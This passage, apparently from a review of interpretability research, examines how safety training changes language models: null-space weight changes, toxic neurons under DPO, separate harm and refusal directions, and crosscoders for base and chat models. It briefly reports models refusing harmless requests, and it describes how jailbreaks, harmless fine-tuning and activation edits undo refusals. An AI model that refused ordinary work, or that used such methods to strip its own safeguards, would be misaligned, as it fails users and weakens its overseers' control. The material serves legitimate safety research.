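$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For a safe input $(1, 0)$, the output is $(1, 0, 0)$ both before and after training. For an unsafe input $(1, 1)$, training changes the output from $(1, 1, 0)$ to $(1, 1, 3)$. The old matrix always gave 0 in the third place, so a later layer can treat a large third number as a signal to refuse. The first two numbers haven't changed, so the network can still compute whatever it used to compute from them.

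Deleting the effect of harmfulness would require a different $\Delta W$, with −1 in the second row and second column and zeros elsewhere. The unsafe input would then give $(1, 0, 0)$. But the output of this $\Delta W$ lies in the second direction, which the old matrix already used. In general, if $P$ projects onto the directions that the old matrix can produce and $\Delta W a$ is perpendicular to all of them, then for any input $a$

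$$P\,(W_{\text{old}}\,a + \Delta W a) = W_{\text{old}}\,a.$$

This kind of change leaves the layer's old output intact, so it removes nothing there. A later layer might still use the new signal to suppress or cancel the old one.

Jain and colleagues measured the left null space of the weight matrix, which consists of the output directions that the matrix can't produce. Their abstract describes safety training as moving unsafe inputs into the "null space" of the weights. This can wrongly suggest that the layer ignores those inputs, because "null space" normally means the inputs that a matrix turns into zero.

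### How strong the geometric evidence is

Real weight changes are less tidy than the example. To analyse them, Jain and colleagues used the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\mathsf T}.$$

Part $i$ measures how far the input points along $v_i$, multiplies that by the singular value $\sigma_i$, and writes the result along the output direction $u_i$. For each $u_i$, the researchers computed what share of its length lies outside the directions that $W_{\text{old}}$ produces. This share was very large for safety-trained models, and clearly larger than for a comparison model that had received more ordinary instruction training.

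That comparison matters because the shape of the matrix partly accounts for a large share. The first MLP matrix turns 192 numbers into 768, so its outputs can fill at most 192 of 768 dimensions. A random direction would have on average 75% of its squared length, or about 87% of its length, outside them. Llama's MLP blocks also expand their input, so a large share is less surprising there too. The second MLP matrix, which turns 768 numbers back into 192, is a better test because at full rank it could produce every direction. Jain and colleagues found the same pattern there, but only when they counted as unused the directions that together carry the last 1% of the old matrix's squared size. In that layer, safety training mostly added changes in directions the old matrix rarely used, rather than ones it could not produce.

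The evidence for the second property is more direct. It comes from computing $\sigma_i\, v_i \cdot a$ for each prompt, which measures how strongly part $i$ of $\Delta W$ responds to the input $a$. A few parts responded strongly to unsafe prompts, while the response to safe prompts was close to zero. The contrast was sharper with DPO than with supervised training, and sharper at the higher learning rate. Inputs that got past the safety training produced little response in $\Delta W$, and the network processed them much like safe ones. This is consistent with safety training adding a new dependence on the input that produces refusals, while the old computation still runs when that addition doesn't respond.

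The Llama check is weaker than the synthetic one. Meta never released a Llama-2 with instruction tuning but no safety training, so the "before" model was the pretrained one, and $\Delta W$ includes the effects of all the chat training. Jain and colleagues tested short instructions, such as designing a bicycle or a bomb, and found that safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters of activations in the chat versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, but not in the pretrained Llama-2. In Llama-2, training also moved the activations for unsafe prompts further outside their old range than those for safe prompts, especially in deep layers. General chat training could account for some of this.

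### One dominant direction, and scaling the change

Safety training also changed how the synthetic model's activations vary across unsafe prompts. Jain and colleagues measured this variation with a covariance matrix. After DPO at the higher learning rate, the covariance matrix's largest singular value made up about 62% of the sum of its singular values for unsafe prompts and 12% for safe ones, so most of the variation among unsafe prompts lay along a single direction. This may be because the model now gives all unsafe prompts the same answer, so they differ mainly in how strongly they trigger the refusal.

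To test whether $\Delta W$ causes the changed behaviour, they added it in different amounts:

$$W_\alpha = W_{\text{old}} + \alpha\, \Delta W, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.5.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the old one by construction, so the return of its behaviour doesn't show that the old mechanism survived training. As $\alpha$ rose, the clusters of safe and unsafe activations moved steadily further apart, and in Llama-2 they kept separating beyond $\alpha = 1$, the point where Meta's training had stopped. With supervised training, an $\alpha$ above 1 made the synthetic model more resistant to attack, with little loss of performance on safe requests. It gave no such gain with DPO or unlearning. Supervised training had apparently made a useful change that was too small. Scaling that change up is rescaling in the sense used here, applied to a dependence that safety training had added. Adding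 the $\Delta W$ from unlearning to the supervised model also helped, so the two methods seem to produce partly interchangeable changes.

### Lower sensitivity to unsafe inputs

Jain and colleagues also measured how much small changes to a prompt affect the model. They defined local sensitivity at input $x$ as the length of the gradient, $\lVert \nabla_x z_{\max}(x) \rVert$, where $z_{\max}(x)$ is the highest logit for the first output symbol. After safety training, sensitivity fell for unsafe prompts and rose for safe ones. The fall was largest with DPO and unlearning, and models trained with these methods were also harder to fool than those given supervised training.

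The highest logit belongs to the first symbol of the forbidden answer before training and to the null symbol afterward, so the fall in sensitivity compares two different outputs. It does not show that the models stopped depending on the content of unsafe prompts, because the logit of the forbidden answer might depend on the prompt as strongly as before. Testing this would require measuring that same logit's sensitivity throughout training.

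The researchers point out that uniform refusals also lower the sensitivity by themselves. The same refusal suits every request for bomb-making instructions, so it doesn't have to change with the details of the question as a good answer about bicycles does. The refusal logit can be almost flat across unsafe prompts even though it changes sharply between unsafe and safe ones, so here too the gradient is a poor measure of how much the model depends on its input.

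The results for the synthetic model suggest that safety training added a response to unsafe combinations and left the old weights largely in place. It is less clear how much the training also weakened the old path to the forbidden answer, but the last column of the table suggests that this depended on the method and the learning rate.

### Toxic vectors that stay in place

Lee, Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about toxic language in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (January 2024), which applied DPO to GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model. They first trained a linear probe to distinguish toxic from non-toxic comments, then found the 128 value vectors in the MLP blocks closest to the probe's direction. Many of these promoted insults and swear words. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453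 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

DPO lowered the score to 0.208, yet the toxic vectors hardly changed. Every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version (1 means the same direction). The toxic vectors' coefficients fell because DPO had shifted the residual stream so that it matched the toxic neurons' key vectors (the pattern detectors $k_i$) less well.

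The shift came from many tiny changes in earlier layers. GPT-2 uses GELU, which gives an inactive neuron a small negative coefficient instead of zero. Suppose the coefficient is −0.1 and training moves the neuron's value vector by −0.01 in some direction. The neuron then adds $(-0.1)(-0.01) = 0.001$ in that direction, and a thousand such neurons together add 1. Lee and colleagues found that most value vectors had moved opposite to the overall shift, as this explanation predicts. They suggest that DPO spreads the change across many small updates because its loss keeps the model close to the original. The "wrappers" in the 2023 counting study came from training without such a restraint.

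Multiplying the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten in the DPO-tuned model raised toxicity to 0.458, about its level before DPO. This proves that the neurons can still produce toxic text, but not that the edit reversed what DPO had done. Multiplying the keys by ten can drive the neurons far beyond their normal range, and it would probably make the original GPT-2 more toxic too.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

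Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this account on GPT-2 and three newer models. They patched each pre-DPO model by setting chosen neurons to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of the fall in toxicity. They compared this with patching every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, about half of all MLP neurons. The last two columns give the share of DPO's effect that each patch reproduced.

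| Model | Toxicity before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 117% |

The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of DPO's effect, and for almost none of it in Llama and Gemma. This refutes the idea that DPO works mainly by suppressing a few toxic neurons. The value vectors again barely changed, so the other half of the earlier finding still holds.

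Yang and colleagues sort the toxicity-reducing neurons into four groups, according to whether a neuron's value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether its activation was positive or negative before DPO. The groups cover every combination of these two signs, so they are not four separate mechanisms. In Llama, each group holds about a quarter of the neurons. Some shares exceed 100% because this patch leaves out the other half of the neurons, which push more towards toxicity after DPO. Patching only that other half made the models more toxic.

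Almost any small change spread over a whole network would push some neurons toward toxicity and others away from it, so these opposing effects are weak evidence that DPO "balances" them, as Yang and colleagues say it does. Between 52% and 58% of neurons moved away from toxicity, which is slightly more than half. The patches also used one average activation per neuron for all prompts, all of which were meant to provoke toxic text. The results therefore show that a constant shift can reproduce much of DPO's effect on such prompts, but not how the shift varies with the input.

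Yang and colleagues next tried to reproduce DPO's effect without any training. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. The resulting toxicity scores were at or below DPO's in all four models, though the quality of the text fell somewhat. Small shifts across many neurons can therefore make a model much less toxic without changing its weights. Yang and colleagues suspect that equally small disturbances would bring the toxicity back, but this doesn't follow from their result and they did not test it.

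### Tests on newer models

If safety training changes the weights along distinct directions, a developer might protect those directions while fine-tuning the model on something else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the weight change from the base model to the released chat version, and from the base model to a version they had trained only on safe responses. The second change avoids some of the mixing that weakens the earlier Llama check. They then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics, harmful answers or a mixture, and compared the resulting weight changes with the top singular directions of the original two.

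The top directions were not specific to safety, since harmful training used them no more than training on mathematics did. Ponkshe and colleagues found that, for both kinds of training, keeping only the part of the weight change from later training that lay in those directions had more effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions. For example, when they trained Qwen-2.5 1.5B on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers, keeping the top half of the directions gave 55% accuracy in mathematics and a harmfulness score of 1.80 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 52% and 1.68 for a random half. The results were similar for a model whose safety training used only DPO.

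This counts against a separate safety channel in the weights, but it doesn't contradict the finding that $\Delta W$ acts mainly on unsafe inputs. Ponkshe and colleagues compared the directions that weight changes write to, while the earlier finding concerned which inputs the changes act on. In the small example, safety training writes to the third output, and later training on mathematics could write to the same output in response to different inputs.

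They also found that activations for harmful and useful prompts vary along overlapping directions, and concluded that safety is not linearly separable. The overlap does not show this, because two clusters can spread out in the same directions and still have different centres, in which case a linear probe can separate them. The overlap is compatible with the separate clusters that Jain and colleagues found in Llama.

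Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, look for the important directions in another way. They ask which small changes to the weights would damage safe behaviour most, and argue that these lie in a small subspace where the loss curves sharply. If $\Delta\theta$ is a later change to the weights and the matrix $F$ measures this curvature, the damage is approximately

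$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\mathsf T} F\, \Delta\theta.$$

Springer and colleagues prove that unrelated fine-tuning can do harm even if training starts out perpendicular to the sensitive directions, because the curvature of the new task's loss can bend its path towards them. By contrast, a random change to a billion weights would put only about a millionth of its squared length into a subspace of 1,000 dimensions. When the path does bend, the distance moved in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time $t$. Damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least as $t^4$. Early in training, doubling the time would multiply this lower bound by sixteen.

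The proof assumes that this bending occurs, so it doesn't establish that every kind of fine-tuning erodes safety. It does show why the singular directions of $\Delta W$ may be a poor guide to which weight changes matter for safety. Those directions show where safety training changed the weights most, but these large changes may have little effect on refusals, which may depend on smaller ones.

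## Whether refusal uses a recognition of harm that was already there

To refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, a model needs two links: one from the words of the request to an internal signal of harm, and one from that signal to a refusal. Jain and colleagues' small network had to learn both during safety training. If a large language model already represents harm before safety training, the training only needs to add the second link.

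### Two signals at two positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the full prompt, after the fixed tokens that close the user's turn. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which average was closer to the activations for each of the model's mistakes (harmful requests it answered and harmless ones it refused).

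When a model refused a harmless request, its internal representation at the end of the instruction mostly resembled those of other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, the representation resembled those of other refused requests, though in Llama-2 only in later layers. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

The researchers also asked the models whether harmless prompts, such as "how to kill the lights in my room?", could cause harm. The expected answer is no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations pushed the models towards yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave the answer at no. This difference suggests that the two directions carry different signals.

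Zhao and colleagues also found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests had little effect on its harmfulness signal, so a model can stop refusing such requests even though the signal remains. But all three models had already gone through safety training, so these experiments can't show when the harmfulness and refusal signals first appeared.

### Harm is readable before safety training

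To find out, Weng and colleagues compared 18 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. For each layer, the researchers trained linear probes to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using only the vector that the attention block or the MLP adds to the residual stream.

In all 36 models, the probes did better on average with attention outputs than with MLP outputs, and the gap was largest in early layers. The MLP outputs also contained information about harm, but adding them to the stream didn't make the two kinds of prompt easier to separate, perhaps because the stream already held the same information. Instruction tuning didn't consistently improve the probes' scores for either component, and the MLP scores tended to fall.

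This is good evidence that information about harm is available before training, but weaker evidence that training leaves the first link unchanged. A probe can succeed by picking up on vocabulary, and its score can't rise much if it is already nearly perfect. Training could also make the signal stronger, or easier for later layers to use, without changing how well a probe separates the prompts.

### A score for refusal writing

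For the second link, Weng and colleagues measured how much each component pushes the model towards refusal. They chose a set $R$ of tokens typical of refusals and a set $C$ typical of compliance. At any point in the network, they used the logit lens to convert the residual stream $h$ into logits $z(h)$, and computed

$$E(h) = \log \sum_{r \in R} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in C} e^{z_c(h)}.$$

If a component adds the vector $u$ to the stream, its refusal writing is $E(h+u) - E(h)$. To ignore components that push towards refusal on every prompt, the researchers averaged this over harmful prompts and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

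$$W = \big\langle E(h+u) - E(h) \big\rangle_{\text{harmful}} - \big\langle E(h+u) - E(h) \big\rangle_{\text{harmless}}.$$

For example, an MLP that raises $E$ by 3 on harmful prompts and by 1 on harmless prompts has $W = 2$.

Summed over all layers, the MLPs' $W$ was higher after instruction tuning in all 18 pairs, while the total for attention rose in only 12. The MLPs in different layers also opposed each other less. Their negative contributions cancelled 78% of the positive ones in the base models but only 32% after tuning, so the net effect would have increased even if no MLP had written more strongly.

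To check whether the MLPs had simply started writing more strongly towards all words, Weng and colleagues compared the positive writing towards refusal words with that towards 16 other word lists. The ratio rose from 1.10 to 4.20 for MLPs and from 0.77 to 1.63 for attention. The median share of the MLPs' positive writing that came from the last quarter of the layers also rose, from 23% to 64%.

### How much of the increase follows from the definition

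Some of this increase was inevitable. Each component's writing is $E$ after it minus $E$ before it, so the intermediate values cancel when we add up the writing of all attention blocks and MLPs. The sum is the gap in $E$ between harmful and harmless prompts at the output, minus the gap at the start. With a chat template, the final token is the same for every prompt, so the gap at the start is zero.

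In the tuned Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, the MLPs contributed 12.32 and attention −0.05, for a gap of 12.27 at the output. Any model that learns to refuse harmful requests in these words while answering harmless ones will show a larger total gap, so the new finding is that the MLPs account for most of it.

The depth result has a different problem. Weng and colleagues gave each tuned model its chat template and measured it just before the answer, but measured each base model at the last token of the input. A base model may continue a request instead of answering it, so we wouldn't expect much refusal writing at that token even if the model could refuse in a conversation.

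They therefore repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models the same plain text, which ended with "Assistant response:".

| Model | MLP writing, base | MLP writing, tuned | Ratio | Share in last quarter, base | Share in last quarter, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.1 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 25% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 14.7 | 3.0 | 72% | 79% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 33% | 22% |
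| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7 | 4.7 | 1.3 | 50% | 43% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 21% | 61% |
| Gemma-4-12B | −1.7 | 7.8 | (negative) | 20% | 15% |

MLP writing still rose in every pair, though only slightly in two. The share in the last quarter of the layers rose in only two pairs, so much of the jump from 23% to 64% may come from the different inputs. This check has its own bias, since a tuned model may refuse less readily without its usual template. It also covered only the strength and depth of the writing, so the rise in specificity from 1.10 to 4.20 is still based on the comparison with different inputs.

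The choice of words also matters. In three models, Weng and colleagues tried three other word lists, two of them derived from the models' own answers. The MLP total was higher after tuning in all 12 combinations of model and list, and it exceeded the attention total in 11. These lists are still based on how tuned models refuse, with openings such as "I" and "can't". A base model that answered "That would be illegal" would score low on them, so some of the measured increase may reflect a new way of phrasing refusals.

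### Does the recognition drive the refusal?

Weng and colleagues tested whether the harm signal in attention causes the writing in the MLPs, which the scores don't show. They took matched harmful and harmless prompts and copied the outputs of selected attention layers from the harmful run into the harmless one, just before the answer. This raised $E$ in most models. They then repeated the patch while holding selected later MLPs at their original outputs. If the attention signal acts through those MLPs, holding them fixed should block its effect.

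Holding the later MLPs fixed blocked 64% of the attention patch's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, 65% in Qwen3-8B and 82% in Gemma-4-12B, but only 19% in Qwen3.5-9B. The models' answers changed accordingly. Gemma refused 14 of 100 harmless requests normally, 58 with the attention patch, and 16 when the later MLPs were also held fixed. In Qwen3.5-9B, the patch didn't change the number of refusals.

Holding attention fixed at the same later layers, instead of the MLPs, blocked at most 19% of the effect in the three models tested, so MLPs seem to have a special role. Their exact location matters less, since holding randomly chosen later MLPs fixed blocked 49% of the effect in Llama and 74% in Gemma, although only 30% in Qwen3-8B.

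The experiment established the link in trained models but leaves open whether those models use the signal that the base model already had. To test this, one could copy the base model's early activations into the trained model and see whether its later layers still produce a refusal. They may not, because Zhou found that instruction-tuned late layers had much less effect when they followed the base model's early layers. That finding didn't concern harm specifically, but it suggests that training may also change the early signal in ways a probe doesn't detect.

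The link also acts just before the visible answer. In six Qwen models that reason before answering, probes could detect harm throughout the reasoning, but MLP refusal writing stayed weak until that point, when its median jumped to 16.8. The median was nearly as high (13.9) with reasoning switched off.

A jailbreak can succeed because the model only weakly recognizes harm or because that recognition doesn't lead to refusal. Weng and colleagues found that one family of attacks produced weak harm signals, while two others produced stronger harm signals but still little refusal writing. They also used the two measurements to decide which reminder, if any, to add to a prompt. Across jailbreaks and harmless requests, the average error was 30% with both measurements, compared with 38% using harm recognition alone and 35% using refusal writing alone.

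### Where training puts the second link

Moving weights between models gives different evidence about depth. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) replaced parts of a less safe model with the corresponding weights from a safety-trained version. They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that only the safety-trained model had refused, 30 from each of three benchmarks. In a DeepSeek model based on Qwen, the new MLP weights restored 19, 17 and 27 of the 30 refusals on the three benchmarks, and the new attention weights restored 5, 2 and 10. MLP weights also restored more refusals than attention weights in a Llama pair.

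Zong and colleagues' results agree with Weng and colleagues' about MLPs, but not about late layers. When Zong and colleagues added MLP weights in blocks of four layers, a greedy search picked layers 8 to 11 first in all six trials, in models with 28 or 32 layers. Replacing only the last five layers restored at most 7 refusals out of 30. Both results could be right, since the weights that change a decision can be in different layers from those where its effect on the output words appears. For example, training might change the middle layers so that existing late layers produce a refusal.

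The blocks also interacted, so we shouldn't think of the second link as a sum of independent parts. In five of the six trials, adding more safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusals. In the DeepSeek model, replacing all the MLP weights also made the hybrid refuse 11 of 30 harmless prompts.

The training method also affects which components most influence refusal. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, fine-tuned three base models in three ways: on plain refusals, on refusals preceded by reasoning, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the component with the largest effect after training on plain refusals was an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, it was a late MLP that supported refusal. MLPs therefore commonly, but not always, have the largest effect.

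### One direction or several

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction in the residual stream strongly mediated refusal in each chat model they studied. In a 2025 study cited by Zong and colleagues, Wollschläger and colleagues argued that refusal involves multi-dimensional cones containing many directions.

Comparing models before and after training also raises the question of whether the trained direction existed in the base model. Nguyen and colleagues found that each of three training methods moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those the other two methods produced. The two methods without reasoning gave directions more similar to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. If training only amplified the base model's direction, we would expect all three methods to stay close to it.

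Once supervised training has established a direction, later training seems to disturb it less. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) took refusal vectors from models after supervised fine-tuning and tested them after further training. In four model families, the vectors still worked after all but one of the later training methods tested.

### What refusal uses

A model might represent the harmfulness of a request in the same way it represents the wrongness of lying or cruelty, and its refusals might use that representation. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested this in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, mainly on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers also released checkpoints from its training. He built three moral directions by comparing activations on morally loaded and neutral texts.

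These directions formed early. After 1,000 training steps, their cosine similarity to those in the final base model was already 0.869, and it reached 0.999 by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them in place.

The refusal direction had a much weaker precursor in the base model. Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between the base model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and compared it with the trained model's refusal direction. The cosine similarity was 0.155, while 95% of random directions with matched variance scored below 0.070. The similarity stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 over the 13 pretraining checkpoints tested, so the base model was not drifting towards the later direction. A general rotation of 40 degrees would not explain such a low value. However, a base model has not learned to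 refuse, so its direction may represent harm instead of a tendency to refuse. Chat models represent these two things separately, which makes the low similarity less surprising.

The main experiment used 42 pairs of closely matched requests, one harmful and one harmless. Reblitz-Richardson copied activations from one request to the other, but only along a chosen number of moral directions. He then measured what share of the effect of copying the full activations remained, on both the refusal signal and the moral judgment signal.

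| Moral directions copied | Share of effect on moral judgment | Share of effect on refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 |

Copying a single harm direction transferred 0.33 of the effect on refusal, and adding more moral directions did not increase that share. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal depends on a narrow harm signal and uses little of what the model represents about morality.

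The evidence for this contrast is suggestive but weak. The confidence interval for the difference between judgment and refusal ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. The main experiment also measured an internal signal rather than refusals. In a separate test, OLMo refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests.

Other models gave different results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the moral directions transferred 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment, so Llama seems to use moral content broadly. The result for Qwen2.5-7B fell in between and was inconclusive. For the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, Reblitz-Richardson reported only a correlation between the harm and refusal directions.

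About three quarters of what drives refusal in OLMo lay outside the moral directions. He showed that the moral directions predate safety training, but that doesn't establish whether the rest does too. The evidence that refusal uses an older signal of harm therefore still depends on the probes of base models.

### What harmless fine-tuning does to the second link

If the two links are separate, later training could damage one and spare the other. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that ordinary fine-tuning does this. After they fine-tuned each model on 100 harmless examples, the share of harmful test prompts that received an unsafe answer rose from 6% to 75% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less, from 69% to 55% in Llama and from 74% to 70% in Qwen. With LoRA, which restricts weight changes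 to a small number of directions, the unsafe share stayed below 5% in both models after 100 examples, although it reached 45% in Llama after 5,000.

The researchers then tracked logits across the layers of a Llama model to which they had given extra safety training. After harmless fine-tuning, the logits for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but they were outweighed by the logits for compliance words, which rose earlier and higher. This resembles the displacement that Jain and colleagues described in 2023, except that here it works against safety training.

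Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Doing this at the final layer restored 96.9% of refusal's original lead over compliance, and they conclude that the final layer is the dominant cause of the change. The result can't support that conclusion, because a patch so close to the output would restore almost the full lead wherever the damage had occurred.

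A measurement on the weights has a similar weakness. The researchers estimated how sharply the log probability of a refusal responds to changes in each part of the network. In the final layer's MLP, this sensitivity increased 11.2-fold after harmless fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for a science quiz. But the gradient of a log probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches one, so a model that always refuses will show low sensitivity, and one that has stopped refusing will usually show more. The lost refusals may partly explain the increase, though they wouldn't explain why the sensitivity of the middle layers fell further.

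Recovery is better evidence that the first link survived. Ten safety examples brought the share of unsafe answers back to 0% in both model families, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples. A model that had to learn from scratch which requests are harmful would probably need more. A control model without safety training would make this argument much stronger, as it did in the counting experiments. Guo and colleagues also found that starting the answer with an apology reduced unsafe answers from 60% to 2% in one model, but this is weaker evidence because almost any language model will tend to continue an apology with a refusal.

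### Rescaling or addition?

Suppose that $r$ is the model's estimate of how harmful a request is, and the logit difference in favour of refusal is $ar$. If training leaves $r$ unchanged and raises $a$ from 0.2 to 4, refusal depends on $r$ 20 times as strongly as before, which fits the definition of rescaling. If $a$ had started at 0, the same training would have added a dependence. With a tolerance of 0.5, a starting value of 0.2 would also count as zero, so the change would be classed as adding a dependence.

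By this measure, the results differ across the six pairs that received identical inputs. In Gemma-2-9B, most of the MLPs' effect towards refusal was already present before training, so a ratio of 1.3 is plainly rescaling. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, a small effect grew more than fivefold, and whether that counts as rescaling is debatable. In Gemma-4-12B, the MLPs slightly favoured compliance on harmful prompts before training and strongly favoured refusal afterwards, so the effect changed sign. Some base models also refuse openly. Nguyen and colleagues found refusal phrases in the base Qwen3-8B's answers to 17% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, compared with 0.4% for the base Gemma-2-9B.

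But a larger effect can come from a new path as well as a stronger old one. The base models' MLPs pushed towards refusal words hardly more than towards other word lists, OLMo's later refusal direction barely resembled its precursor, and different training methods produced different directions in the same model. These findings suggest that training added new paths through the model's components, even where the output shows only a faint effect growing stronger. None is decisive, because the first rests on unequal inputs and the other two compare trained directions with a base direction that may represent only harm.

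Effects on individual prompts would provide a better test than averages. If training multiplied an existing link by 20, each prompt should push the trained model towards refusal about 20 times as strongly as it pushed the base model. If training built a new link, the two sets of effects could be almost unrelated. This matters for safety because an amplified link would keep the base model's blind spots, which researchers could look for before safety training begins. A new link's blind spots would depend on the examples used to train it.

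## Comparing features and circuits before and after training

The experiments on refusal began with features the researchers had chosen in advance, such as harm, so they could miss a change nobody thought to test for. Researchers can make a broader comparison by listing all the features they can find in both models, or by mapping the connections between each model's components. With either method, a feature or connection that has only grown stronger can look new.

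### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder is a small network that describes the activations of two models with a shared dictionary. Each entry, called a latent, is a candidate feature, such as "the user wants a summary". *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examines how well crosscoders identify the features that chat training adds.

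The researcher runs the same text $x$ through the base model and the chat model and records the activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ at the same layer. From both together, the crosscoder computes how strongly each latent $j$ is active, $f_j(x) \ge 0$. It then rebuilds each model's activation using vectors specific to that model:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

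In the original version, training minimizes

$$\tfrac12\big\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\big\rVert + \tfrac12\big\lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}}\big\rVert + \mu \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert\big).$$

The first two terms measure the reconstruction errors. The last, an L1 penalty with weight $\mu$, increases the loss for every active latent, so the crosscoder represents each text with only a few of them.

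If a latent helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base vector should shrink to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\Delta_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

A value of 0.5 means equal lengths, and 1 means that the base vector is zero. Minder and colleagues call a latent "chat-only" if its value is at least 0.9. At 0.9, the base vector is still a fifth as long as the chat vector, so even with a perfect crosscoder, a feature that training had made five times stronger would count as chat-only.

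### How shared features come to look new

Minder and colleagues found two ways in which the L1 penalty can produce false chat-only latents. One is complete shrinkage, in which the penalty pushes a short base vector to zero. In a simplified case with one latent and squared errors, the best length for each vector is the feature's true size minus $\mu$, or zero if that is negative. If the feature has size 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and $\mu = 0.3$, the lengths are 0.7 and 0. The latent looks entirely new, although the base model had the feature at 30% of its strength in the chat model.

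In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits a shared feature into a chat-only latent and a base-only latent. If each nonzero decoder vector has length 1 and the activation is 1, a single shared latent adds $\mu(1+1)$ to the loss, and two separate latents add $\mu(1+0) + \mu(0+1)$. Both equal $2\mu$, so the loss does not favor the shared latent.

Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two latents mostly responded to different texts. Chat training may therefore have kept some of the base model's representations but changed which texts trigger them.

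A BatchTopK crosscoder avoids much of the problem by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of texts. Splitting a feature into two latents then uses two of these activations where a shared latent would use one.

### Testing whether a feature is absent or only weaker

Latent scaling takes a supposedly new latent and asks how much of it the base model's activations contain. For texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$, it finds the multiple of the chat vector that best fits those activations:

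$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_{i=1}^n \big\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\rVert^2 .$$

If the chat vector has length 1, the solution is

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\; d_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x_i)}{\sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}.$$

The same calculation on the chat model's activations gives $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$, and the test score is the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the feature, and a ratio near 1 means it has the feature at about the same strength as the chat model.

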